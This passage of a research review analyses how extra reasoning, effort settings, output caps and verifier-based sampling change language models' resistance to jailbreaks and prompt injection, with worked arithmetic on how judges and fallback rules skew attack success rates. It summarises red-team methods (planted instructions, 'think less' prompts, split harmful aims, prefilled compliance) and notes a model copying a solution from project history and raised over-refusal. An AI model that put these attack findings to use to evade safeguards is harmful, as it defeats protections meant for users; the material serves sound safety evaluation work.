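Forced continuation can also make a model less accurate. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested it on three R1-Distill models in mathematics, science and coding. Whenever a model finished before using its 32,000 tokens, their program cut the response at the first sign of a conclusion, added "Wait" and made the model continue, up to 20 times. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 29.3% to 24.6% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 54.4% to 50.1% for the one with 7 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about the same, 68.9% without forcing and 70.2% with it. These are averages over 128 attempts per problem, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses.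 As the number of forced restarts rose, the smallest model's average chain grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens and its accuracy kept falling.

In one of their examples, the smallest model correctly solves a geometry problem, answering 113 after 9,287 tokens. It keeps that answer through two forced restarts. After a third, it reopens parts of the problem it had already settled, derives them again by a different route, gets conflicting values and answers 15. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that models like these already check their own work, so "Wait" leads them to doubt a sound result. This may be why forcing helped the model that Muennighoff and colleagues had trained on only 1,000 chains but hurt two of these models.

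Forcing a model to continue reasoning can repair bad answers and spoil good ones, so the net effect depends on how many of each there are. Suppose that a forced continuation turns a bad answer into a good one with probability c and a good answer into a bad one with probability d. If a share p of the answers was good before, the new share is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c, which is higher than p only when p is below c/(c + d). With c = 10% and d = 5%, that threshold is two thirds, so forcing raises the share of good answers for a model that starts at 50% and lowers it for one that starts at 90%.

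For safety, "good" means a refusal or some other safe reply. The R1-Distill models started low on StrongReject, with four of the six below 50%, so they had many bad answers to correct and fewer good ones to spoil. There is little reason to expect the same gain from a model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests. The rates c and d also vary between models. The smallest model in the mathematics tests started at only 29% accuracy and still got worse, so its threshold must have been below 29%.

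Forced continuation can also raise the average share of safe responses without making the model reliably safe on more requests. Jiang and colleagues drew five responses to each of 60 StrongReject requests. With forced continuation, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses rose from 35.3% to 45.0%. The share of requests for which all five responses were safe stayed at 15.0%, so an attacker with five tries would have succeeded on as many requests as before. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures. Its share of safe responses rose from 58.0% to 83.3%, and its share of requests with five safe responses rose from 26.7% to 56.7%.

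### One cap for reasoning and answer

An ordinary output cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a long chain of reasoning can reach the cap before the answer is complete.

Nie and colleagues measured how often this happens. With a cap of 256 tokens on school mathematics problems, 98.6% of the responses from Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode hit the cap, and accuracy was 18.0%, against 87.5% with reasoning off. With a cap of 512, 37.4% of the responses finished and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the rest, 31.8% were correct, because the scoring program could sometimes find a usable number in the unfinished text. Together these give the overall accuracy:

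0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The model reasoned very well when it had enough tokens to finish. Larger models in the wider Qwen family did worse under the same cap because they wrote longer reasoning chains. With a cap of 512 tokens, a 27-billion-parameter model finished only 0.7% of its responses.

The same arithmetic applies to safety, except that the outcome for unfinished responses depends on the judge. A judge that checks for harmful detail will find none in an empty reply and will count the attack as a failure. A test that searches for a secret passcode, or for the planted recommendation on the hotel page, will do the same. A judge that checks for refusal phrases will also find none, but may count the attack as a success.

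Suppose a model complies with harmful requests in 40% of the responses it finishes, whatever the cap. It finishes 25% of its responses under a small cap and 90% under a large one. The unfinished responses contain neither harmful detail nor a refusal.

| Judge | Attack success rate, small cap | Attack success rate, large cap |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for harmful detail | 10% | 36% |
| Looks for phrases of refusal | 85% | 46% |

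The first judge rates the model much less safe when it has more room for reasoning, while the second rates it much safer. The model's behaviour is the same, and only the share of broken replies has changed.

This problem probably does not explain Wu and colleagues' results. Their budget applied only to the reasoning, and a broken reply would have counted as resisting an injection or keeping a secret. Such errors would have made small budgets look safer, but Wu and colleagues found that small budgets were less safe.

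In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 reason and capped its entire output at 256, 512 or about 8,000 tokens. They scored the responses with a judge built by their own company, HydroX AI. Shorter outputs scored as less safe overall, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for shorter reasoning. The pattern also varied by attack. Longer outputs were safer against requests hidden in text pictures but less safe against requests in cipher. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning made up a smaller share of the output as the cap rose, which they interpret as a shift in the model's style towards direct answers. A simpler explanation is that reasoning often left no room for an answer within 256 tokens. The judge was then scoring unfinished reasoning, which may well have affected the safety results.

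Giving the answer its own token allowance prevents long reasoning from using up the tokens needed for it. Nie and colleagues pass the reasoning, finished or not, to a second run of the same model with reasoning off, which writes the answer. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a system that first tried to answer directly and used this method for the harder ones reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for ordinary reasoning under a shared cap of 4,096 tokens. Safety researchers who must use a shared cap can at least report how many responses hit it and score those separately.

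## Effort settings offered through APIs

Customers of most commercial models cannot edit the chain of thought, so they get an effort setting instead. Zaremba and colleagues requested more compute in this way, and their results are some of the strongest evidence that longer reasoning protects a model. Their experiment is hard to repeat on another company's models because a setting with the same name can control something different.

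### What an effort label controls

In some models, the effort label sets a token cap. Sun and colleagues give the example of Qwen3, where the software interrupts the reasoning when the token budget runs out, much as budget forcing does.

More often, developers train the model to reason for longer at higher settings. OpenAI trained its open GPT-OSS models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties and distilled them into one model. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and the budget included the text of tool calls. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value during training, along with a penalty for each token.

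A simple reward of this last kind is R = S − λ(e) × T, where S is the score for the answer, T is the number of tokens written and λ(e) is the penalty per token at effort e. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 2 percentage points. Writing those tokens raises the expected reward if their total penalty is less than 0.02. If the penalty per token is lower at higher effort, the model learns to write more at higher effort before stopping. But it learns these lengths on training problems, and the lengths may not carry over to attacks, which may look nothing like those problems.

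Sun and colleagues also point out that such training doesn't guarantee better results at a higher setting on any particular task. Out of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh, the next level up. At xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. Each task ran once per level, and repeated runs on another benchmark produced such reversals about as often as chance would, so xhigh may not be worse at those eight tasks. Still, a safety average could hide similar reversals. An attack that fails at high effort may succeed at xhigh, and an attacker with several tries can look for such an attack.

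The effort setting can also affect how many steps a model takes when it works as an agent. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, it made an average of 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. GPT-5.6-luna made more calls with reasoning off than at low effort, averaging 21.5 and 5.4 respectively, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Effort can also change the model's strategy. In a test environment where the project's history contained the finished solution, GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

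The number of steps matters for prompt injection because every step can bring in new text. Suppose the hotel assistant opens 10 pages at low effort and 20 at high effort, and every page carries a planted line. Each line has a 4% chance of succeeding at low effort and a 2% chance at high effort, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 33.5% at low effort and 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2% at high effort. Testing the model on one page at a time would show that high effort halved the attack success rate, while scoring whole tasks would show almost no change.

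Finally, the effort label can affect whether the model reasons at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude models decide on each request whether to think and how much. At low effort they skip thinking on simple tasks, at high effort they almost always think, and at max they always do. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within each effort level. The hotel question looks simple, so at low effort the assistant might answer it without reasoning. Raising the effort could change whether the assistant considers the planted line, as well as how long it spends on it.

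Claude models have separate controls for thinking and effort, which can make the lowest settings in a study hard to compare. For Claude Sonnet 5, Sun and colleagues turned thinking off at their "none" setting, and left it on with a specified effort level at the others. On the 2026 AIME mathematics problems, the model got 79.7% of attempts right at "none" and 72.3% at "low". The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. But the model defaults to high effort when a request doesn't specify a level, and effort affects the whole response even without thinking. If the researchers left the level unset at "none", they were comparing high effort without thinking to low effort with thinking.

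Anthropic says its API returns an error if a request to some of its newer models (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) turns thinking off or sets a manual thinking budget. Outside researchers therefore cannot use these models to repeat the on/off and fixed-budget experiments done on open models, and have to rely on effort levels.

### "High" at different companies

The scales do not have the same steps. Sun and colleagues list the settings of eight models, and the number of reasoning levels on either side of "high" varies:

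| Model | Reasoning levels below "high" | Reasoning levels above "high" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna) | low, medium | xhigh, max |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, medium | xhigh, max |
| Inkling | low, medium | max |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low | max |
| Kimi K3 | low | max |
| GLM-5.2 | none | max |

GLM-5.2's lowest reasoning setting, apart from off, is "high". A researcher who tested every model at "high" would therefore be using GLM-5.2's lowest level but GPT-5.6's third.

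Models at the same effort setting also write very different amounts. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, the median output per turn at high effort was 122 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 760 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1,058 for Claude Opus 5. Some of this gap may come from the agent software, since GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. When GPT-6 Astra was raised from medium to high effort, its median output rose from 90 to 122 tokens per turn, but the mean cost of an episode fell from $11.8 to $10.0.

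Researchers who don't set the effort level get different defaults depending on the model. Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Microsoft's developer documentation page *ReasoningEffort type* lists the default as none for GPT-5.1 and medium for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. At default settings, GPT-5 therefore reasons and GPT-5.1 doesn't, so any difference in safety between them could come from that.

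The effort scale can even change between two versions of the same product. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and advises customers to retest all the levels on their own tasks. Software between the user and the model can also affect how the requested level is applied. Docker documents an agent tool that converts the level for some providers and ignores it for others.

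### Did the setting change the reasoning?

The label of an effort setting does little to determine how much a model reasons, so researchers need a manipulation check, a test of whether an intervention changed what it was supposed to change. Here, they would record how much the model reasoned at each setting. Similarly, in a drug trial comparing one pill a day with two, researchers cannot learn what the second pill does if the patients given two take only one.

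If each extra reasoning token changes the attack success rate by β, and the higher setting adds ΔL tokens, the expected change is roughly β × ΔL. When ΔL is close to zero, the expected change is too, whether reasoning has a large effect or none.

A failed check appears in the work of Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. Coding agents wrote programs for simulated robots and then revised them over two rounds of feedback. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 with thinking budgets of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and labelled the two conditions "low" and "high". They then looked up how much the model had thought:

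| Budget per request | Median thinking, first program | Median thinking, feedback rounds | Median thinking per turn | Success, first program | Success after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 18,600 | 15,400 | 387 | 57% | 74% |
| 32,000 tokens | 17,800 | 21,200 | 420 | 41% | 81% |

An eightfold difference in the budget made almost no difference to the first programs. The budget applied to each request, and a session contained dozens of requests, most of them with a few hundred tokens of thinking. Even the smaller budget was about ten times the median turn, so the model rarely reached it. (In the feedback rounds, the larger budget did go with 38% more thinking. The researchers nevertheless call the two sets of sessions indistinguishable.)

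The researchers treat the low-effort and high-effort conditions, and a third labelled "xhigh", as three samples of the same model. Without the check, a reader might have concluded that low effort is better for a first attempt and high effort better for learning from feedback. The xhigh label also needed checking, because the researchers had left the effort level to the settings on each machine. They could confirm xhigh from the logs for only 64% of those sessions.

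This study measured task success, but a safety study could fail in the same way and report that reasoning makes no difference. Safety researchers would also have to check how long the model reasons on attacked prompts, because an attack can change this. Zaremba and colleagues showed this with a "think less" attack, a prompt that led the model to cut its reasoning short. It made o1-mini much more vulnerable and o1-preview somewhat less so. In most of their other tests, the attack left the amount of reasoning about the same or increased it, so those attacks did not work by reducing the model's reasoning.

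### More compute for o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied the company's first two reasoning models, both now outdated. The models had already had ordinary safety training, but the researchers did not train either one against the attacks, tell it what attack to expect or, outside their image tests, add any defensive prompt. They only requested more reasoning, as a user might for a difficult mathematics problem.

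The researchers built most of their tasks around unambiguous rules. In the mathematics tests, the model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a browsing test, the model answered a question from a web page with planted instructions, and the attacker won if the model printed one particular word. Human graders and the automated grader agreed on every browsing case the researchers compared.

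The tests also varied the attacker's resources. Depending on the test, the attacker could add more examples of the behaviour it wanted, plant more instructions, or try again up to 25 times with another model's help. More resources raised its success rate. But when the attacker put examples in the prompt, its success rate on the mathematics tasks tended to zero as the model reasoned more, for any fixed amount of resources. In the browsing test, the success rate also reached zero in most settings. Another test let the attacker optimise the numerical inputs to the network directly, which no API customer can do. More reasoning helped against this attack on nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough control over those inputs still succeeded almost every time.

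In one case, where the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low compute, succeeded more often as compute rose, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues believe that at the lowest levels the model could not work out what the attacker wanted. A researcher who compared only the two lowest levels would have concluded that more reasoning makes the model less safe.

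The horizontal axis in these results may not measure the effort setting alone. The charts leave cells grey where too few samples used a given amount of compute, which suggests that the researchers sorted samples partly by the compute they actually used. If so, the charts mix the effect of the setting with natural variation in length. That variation would probably make the finding look weaker, since attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of runs at most levels.

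The tests with repeated attempts are harder to interpret because the axis shows the model's total compute over a series of attempts, and each series stopped at the first success. A model that resisted all 25 attempts would use more compute than one that gave in on the second, even if it reasoned equally long each time. If the researchers sorted individual series by this total, part of the apparent protection comes from how compute was measured. The single-attempt tests do not have this problem, and they show the same trend.

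### Forty human attackers

The cleanest evidence about requested compute comes from a test in which forty red-teamers, experts who look for ways to make a model misbehave, attacked o1-preview at five compute levels. They tried to get it to produce erotic or extremist content, or to help with illicit behaviour or self-harm. The levels came in random order and the red-teamers did not know which one they were facing, so they could not try harder against one than another.

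The researchers continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. They then tried each one at the four other levels, so that every level was tested against 80 attacks developed at other levels.

| Requested compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

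Attackers needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest level as at the lowest, but the middle three levels were almost the same. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so it is imprecise. If every attempt at a level had the same independent probability of success, the standard error would be about 2.3 attempts at the lowest level and 4.9 at the highest. The gap of 11.6 attempts between them would be a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are too small to distinguish from chance.

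The transferred attacks show a different pattern, with most of the improvement occurring by level 3 and hardly any after it. This comparison may exaggerate the improvement because the levels were tested on different prompts. The lowest level was tested on prompts developed against the highest level but not on its own, while the highest was tested on those developed against the lowest. If prompts that beat a well-defended model tend to be stronger, the lowest level had the harder test. A fairer comparison would use only the 60 prompts from levels 2, 3 and 4, which were used on both.

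### Requests on the edge of the rules

More compute did not help in every test. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking model a harmful question and let it write any prompt that might draw out relevant information. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. In another test, they filled the prompt with examples of compliance. This attack worked less than 5% of the time on harmful questions in their original form but up to 25% of the time on versions reworded as questions about the past, where more reasoning did not seem to help.

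One of the researchers' two explanations is that the rule is ambiguous. In their example, a question about how to plagiarise is reworded to ask how people used to do it, and the model responds with a general account of types of plagiarism. The grader marked this as a failure, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. Even people often disagree about whether such an answer gives real help or only general information. Longer reasoning will not resolve a case that the policy leaves unclear.

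They compare the policy to the law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it cannot make a vague one clear.

The other explanation is that the grader and the model were applying different rules. The grader compared the original harmful question with the model's response to the rewritten one. The attacking model usually began by removing the harmful intent, which could leave a question that the policy allows. A helpful response would then count as a successful attack even though the model had broken none of its own rules. In this case the policy might be clear, and the measurement would be at fault.

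Both explanations predict a flat line, but the first calls for a more precise policy and the second for a better grader. Another test in the paper slightly favours the second. It applied 35 known attacks to 60 harmful questions and averaged the worst tenth of the responses to each question. The model's score improved almost steadily with compute, although the grader also came from StrongReject and the prompts did not state the policy. The attacks in this test came from a fixed list, whereas the attacking model in the other test could keep rewriting a question until little of the harm was left.

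In the human test, expert judges decided which responses broke OpenAI's policies, and more compute also made those violations harder to obtain. These results suggest that reasoning can help against harmful requests as well as planted instructions.

### Harm that the model has to infer

If the ambiguity account is right, more reasoning should also help when a request is clearly harmful but the harm is hard to notice, even if the prompt contains no rule. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, first posted February 2026) reports an experiment that tests this, although the experiment was designed for another purpose.

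The researchers took 100 harmful requests and split each into pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. The model had to combine the pieces in response to a neutral question. They presented the pieces either alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books. As a control, they also inserted the complete request into the text.

The models recognised the complete requests easily. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, responded safely to 98% of them even in the longest texts, but that share fell to about 40% when it had to infer the aim. Difficulty combining the pieces does not explain the drop, because the smaller GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed harmless aims from similar pieces with 95–100% accuracy, and the researchers found a similar pattern for GPT-OSS-120B. The models could respond safely to a stated aim and could reconstruct an aim from pieces, but they often failed to respond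 safely to an aim they had to reconstruct.

More effort helped with exactly this. These are the shares of safe responses when the models had to infer the aim:

| Model and surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

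The manipulation check also showed that the effort setting changed how much the model reasoned. GPT-OSS-20B's average reasoning length rose from 311 characters at low effort to 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, that is an increase from about 80 tokens to nearly 1,000.

Fu and colleagues also report a rise from 27.0% to 64.6% to 80.4% "across context lengths", in a passage about GPT-OSS-120B. The 27.0% cannot be that model's average over the three lengths, because its results of 72% and 12% at the other two lengths would put the average at 28% or more even if every response at 16,000 tokens had been unsafe. The three figures are arithmetically possible for GPT-OSS-20B, but the passage does not attribute them to that model. The results for each model and context length are more reliable.

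This evidence supports the ambiguity account and makes it more precise. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements: the model can separate instructions from data, a safety rule exists, the model knows the rule, and the model can apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim that extra compute helps only with the last. Fu and colleagues' models knew the rule but failed because the request took an unfamiliar form.

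It also counts against one explanation for the flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found in open models, namely that a harmful request comes with no stated rule for the model to apply. Across these tests, what predicts a benefit is whether the violation becomes clear once the model has worked out what the attacker wants:

| Test | Rule stated in the prompt | Violation clear once understood | Effect of requesting more reasoning |
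|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in mathematics problems | Yes | Yes | Attack success fell, often to almost zero |
| Known attacks on harmful questions | No | Usually | Safety score rose almost steadily |
| Human red-teamers | No | Yes, according to expert judges | Attempts per success roughly doubled |
| Harmful questions that a model rewrote | No | Often not | Little or no improvement |
| Harmful aims split into pieces | No | Yes | Safe share rose at every context length tested |

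The last row comes from different models and a different laboratory, and none of these studies varied only the clarity of the rule. The pattern is also partly a judgement made after the fact, since it is easier to call a rule "clear" once the results are known.

Fu and colleagues' analysis of the reasoning text fits the pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, higher effort reduced failures to recognise the harmful aim more than failures in which the model noticed the harm but complied despite a warning. The first kind fell from 72.7% of all responses at low effort to 13.0% at high effort, while the second fell from 20.3% to 10.0%. Missed harm therefore made up 78% of the failures at low effort and 57% at high effort.

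Higher effort may also have made the models more cautious in general, which can increase safe responses but also refusals of harmless requests. In Fu and colleagues' results, one safety-training method raised a small R1-Distill model's share of safe responses from 34.2% to 82.3%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.6% to 41.2%. Even at high effort, GPT-OSS-120B still fulfilled 37% of the harmful aims in the longest texts.

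## Parallel sampling with a safety verifier

Parallel sampling uses extra compute to generate more responses instead of longer reasoning, and a safety verifier picks the one to return. Reported attack success rates fall as the number of samples grows in some studies and rise in others. Simple arithmetic can show that some of this disagreement comes from how the system around the model is built.

### Checking whole responses or parts of them

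Best-of-N sampling returns whichever of N responses the verifier scores highest. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces its standard form to Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a verifier to rank a model's solutions to maths problems.

Tree search applies the verifier while the responses are still incomplete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general procedure as proposing a step, checking partial progress, and then branching, pruning or continuing. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial responses, extends each in several ways, scores the extensions and keeps the best. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations of a partial response and uses their scores to decide which branch to extend next. Both need a process reward model, a verifier that can score unfinished text.

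For the hotel question, best-of-8 would finish all eight answers before scoring any of them. Beam search could drop an answer as soon as praise for the suite appeared in it, and use the remaining compute on other answers.

### Why majority voting does not carry over

Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, works in mathematics when many chains reach the same right answer and the wrong answers are scattered. But Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% accuracy on a set of maths problems, even though 98% of the problems get at least one correct sample.

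Open-ended responses rarely match, so a vote can seldom identify a most common answer. *Saffron-1* gives this as the reason search methods that do well in mathematics lose an advantage in safety.

Labeling each response as a refusal or compliance and taking a majority vote on the labels would make the model safer on prompts it usually refuses and less safe on prompts it usually answers. If 30% of a model's responses to a prompt comply, the majority of five responses complies 16% of the time, and if 60% comply, the majority does so 68% of the time. The labeling also needs a classifier, and a system with a classifier can instead return a refusal whenever any of the five responses is a refusal.

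### A verifier that answers yes or no

The simplest verifier passes or rejects each response, and the system returns a random one of those that pass. Suppose that half of a model's responses to an attack are unsafe, and that the verifier passes 10% of the unsafe ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. For a single response:

- P(unsafe and passes) = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050
- P(safe and passes) = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
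- P(passes) = 0.525

A response that passes is therefore unsafe with probability 0.050 / 0.525, or 9.5%, however many responses are drawn. N affects the overall unsafe rate only by changing the chance that no response passes, which is 0.475^N, so its effect depends on what the system does in that case.

If the verifier rejects all N responses, the system can refuse, and the share of prompts that get an unsafe response is then 0.095 × (1 − 0.475^N). If the system instead returns one of the rejected responses at random, that share rises by 0.947 × 0.475^N, because 94.7% of rejected responses are unsafe.

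| Samples (N) | Nothing passes | Unsafe, if the system then refuses | Unsafe, if it then returns a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 22.6% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 13.9% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Both columns approach 9.5%, one from below and the other from above. A researcher testing the first system would report that more compute makes the model less safe, while a researcher testing the second would report a large improvement. The two systems use the same model, verifier and prompts, and differ only in their fallback rule.

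A third researcher might exclude the prompts the system refused, and would find a rate of 9.5% at every N and therefore no effect. Wachi and colleagues report their rates this way, so any rise they find cannot come from the system refusing less often.

The rise in the first system also has a benefit. Between N = 1 and N = 4, the share of prompts that get a safe response increases from 47.5% to 85.9%. This helps a lot with harmless requests, such as a hotel guest's question about breakfast, but little with harmful ones, where the safe response is usually a refusal anyway.

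Iyengar derives the same formula for correct answers instead of unsafe ones. If a is the probability that a sample is correct and passes, and s is the probability that it passes, the system returns a correct answer with probability (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling, and the probability of returning a correct answer cannot exceed it, however many samples are drawn.

The ceiling depends on the prompt as well as the verifier. With the same verifier error rates, 1.2% of passing responses are unsafe on a prompt where the model fails 10% of the time, compared with 48.6% on a prompt where it fails 90% of the time. An attack can therefore make the filtered output much less safe without raising the verifier's error rates. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes the related point that on difficult prompts, the risk of accepting a bad response grows as the system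 samples more candidates.

Running the verifier several times on each response may help if its mistakes do not repeat. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over three calls would pass 2.8% of unsafe responses and 99.3% of safe ones, reducing the unsafe share of passing responses from 9.5% to 2.7%. If the same 10% of unsafe responses pass every time, further calls will not catch them.

Using several different judges does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This condition held on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Iyengar did not test safety judges, which may share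 more or fewer blind spots.

### Prompts that fail every time

Even a perfect verifier can only choose from the responses the model generates, so the system returns an unsafe response only when all N samples are unsafe. If a fifth of samples are unsafe on 90 out of 100 prompts, and every sample is unsafe on the other 10, the expected rate of unsafe responses is 0.9 × 0.2^N + 0.1. That rate is 28% at N = 1 and 10.1% at N = 4, and it stays above 10% however large N is.

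Predicting the rate at N = 4 from the 28% alone, as if every prompt were equally risky, would give 0.28⁴, or 0.6%. Iyengar found the same kind of error in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem on 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model gave limited help because it tended to fail on the same problems.

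*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested open models that reason about both images and text. For each reasoning step, the system sampled up to 20 candidates and kept the one that a safety reward model scored highest. On the Hades attack benchmark, three models still fell short of the paper's safety threshold with 20 candidates. The same reward model chose the steps and graded them, so a disagreement between verifier and judge cannot explain the failure.

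The researchers then inserted "Wait, think safely" before the model wrote its next step, and two candidates were enough to cross the threshold. The models could evidently produce safe continuations, but hardly ever did under attack. Inserting "Wait, think again" instead, which is close to what budget forcing adds, left the models below the threshold.

Ghosal and colleagues used this to build a defence that adds the phrase only when the safety score drops too low. It cut the attack success rate on Hades from 69.1% to 5.7% for one model, R1-Onevision, and adding the phrase during the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. The phrase may work less well on other attacks, because the researchers selected it with 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing.

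*ReasoningGuard* (2025) inserts a safety phrase into the chain as a reminder, samples several continuations, and picks one using a score for how strongly the network keeps attending to the phrase. In this set-up, safety did improve with a larger sampling budget. The two studies use different models and scores, but their results are consistent with the arithmetic above, in which extra samples help once there is a reasonable chance of sampling a safe continuation.

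### Saffron-1 and the cost of checking

*Saffron-1*, from June 2025, compares best-of-N sampling with tree search at equal compute. The model is Llama 3 8B, and the verifier is Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. The attacker supplies the first ten tokens of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. The paper measures compute in TFLOP, or trillions of arithmetic operations, and includes the compute used by the verifier.

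At around 90 TFLOP, the attack success rate was about 0.5 for best-of-N, 0.7 for beam search and 0.8 for Monte Carlo tree search. This first comparison used a tenth of the benchmark, probably just 32 prompts, because the exact rates reported for the tree searches are all multiples of 1/32. That is too few to be sure of a gap of 0.2, but the ranking was the same on the full benchmark and on a second one.

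The tree searches did worse because they call the verifier so often. Best-of-32 makes 32 calls, one per finished response. A beam search that keeps four partial responses and considers four next tokens for each makes 16 calls per token, or about 512 for a 32-token response. Although the verifier has only an eighth as many parameters as the model, those calls use much of the compute budget.

Doubling the number of branches that beam search explored from each partial response, from two to four, cut the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised compute from 122 to 320 TFLOP. The researchers describe this as a loss of efficiency, which they measure as log(L / TFLOP) / ASR, where ASR is the attack success rate and L is an upper limit on compute that they set at 500 for beam search. If L were above about 3,800, the wider search would be more efficient by the same measure.

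Their remedy is the multifurcation reward model, a verifier that scores every possible next token in one call. An ordinary process reward model takes a partial response and one candidate token and returns a single score. The multifurcation model takes only the partial response and returns a score for each token in the vocabulary. In the example above, this cuts the number of calls from 512 to 128.

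To train the verifier, the researchers used Llama Guard to score 4 million partial responses from an existing set of conversations, then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict those scores one token ahead. Tokens that never occurred in the training text could get arbitrary scores, so the search excludes them.

The resulting search beat the other methods at a budget equal to that of best-of-32:

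| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The attack success rate on Harmful HEx-PHI continued to fall as the search kept more partial responses, from 82.7% with one to 33.6% with 64. The new method needed about 60 TFLOP to reach a rate of about 40%, while the best older method needed about 190 TFLOP.

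The paper does not make clear whether an independent judge produced these figures. It says that a separate model judges the safety of an output, but the only safety model it names is Llama Guard 3 1B, which is also the verifier. If Llama Guard did both jobs, its mistakes would not show up in the results. In the yes/no example, a system that falls back on a random sample would appear to give unsafe responses to 5.1% of prompts at N = 4, when the true figure is 13.9%. The apparent rate would also keep falling towards zero as N grew, while the true rate levelled off at 9.5%. Saffron-1's search might look especially good with Llama Guard as the judge, because the researchers trained its reward model to predict Llama Guard's scores.

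The test has other limits. Responses ended after at most 32 new tokens, about 24 words, so a response that began with a refusal and later complied would have counted as safe. The researchers checked output quality only on harmful prompts and did not report how often the system refused harmless ones. Llama 3 8B is not a reasoning model, and all the extra compute went into searching for the wording of an answer, so the results give little evidence about whether a verifier can select among long chains of thought.

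Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *STAIR*. In February 2025, four months before *Saffron-1*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason in titled steps before answering, then trained a process reward model on the model's ratings of its own answers. The ratings combined a safety score S and a helpfulness score H, both between −1 and 1, as S × H + 2S. This formula ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one, and among equally unsafe answers it ranks the less helpful ones higher.

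Best-of-N sampling and beam search each raised the trained model's StrongReject score under two known attacks by about 0.06, from a starting score of 0.88, where 1 is the safest. StrongReject uses its own scoring method, so these scores did not come from the verifier.

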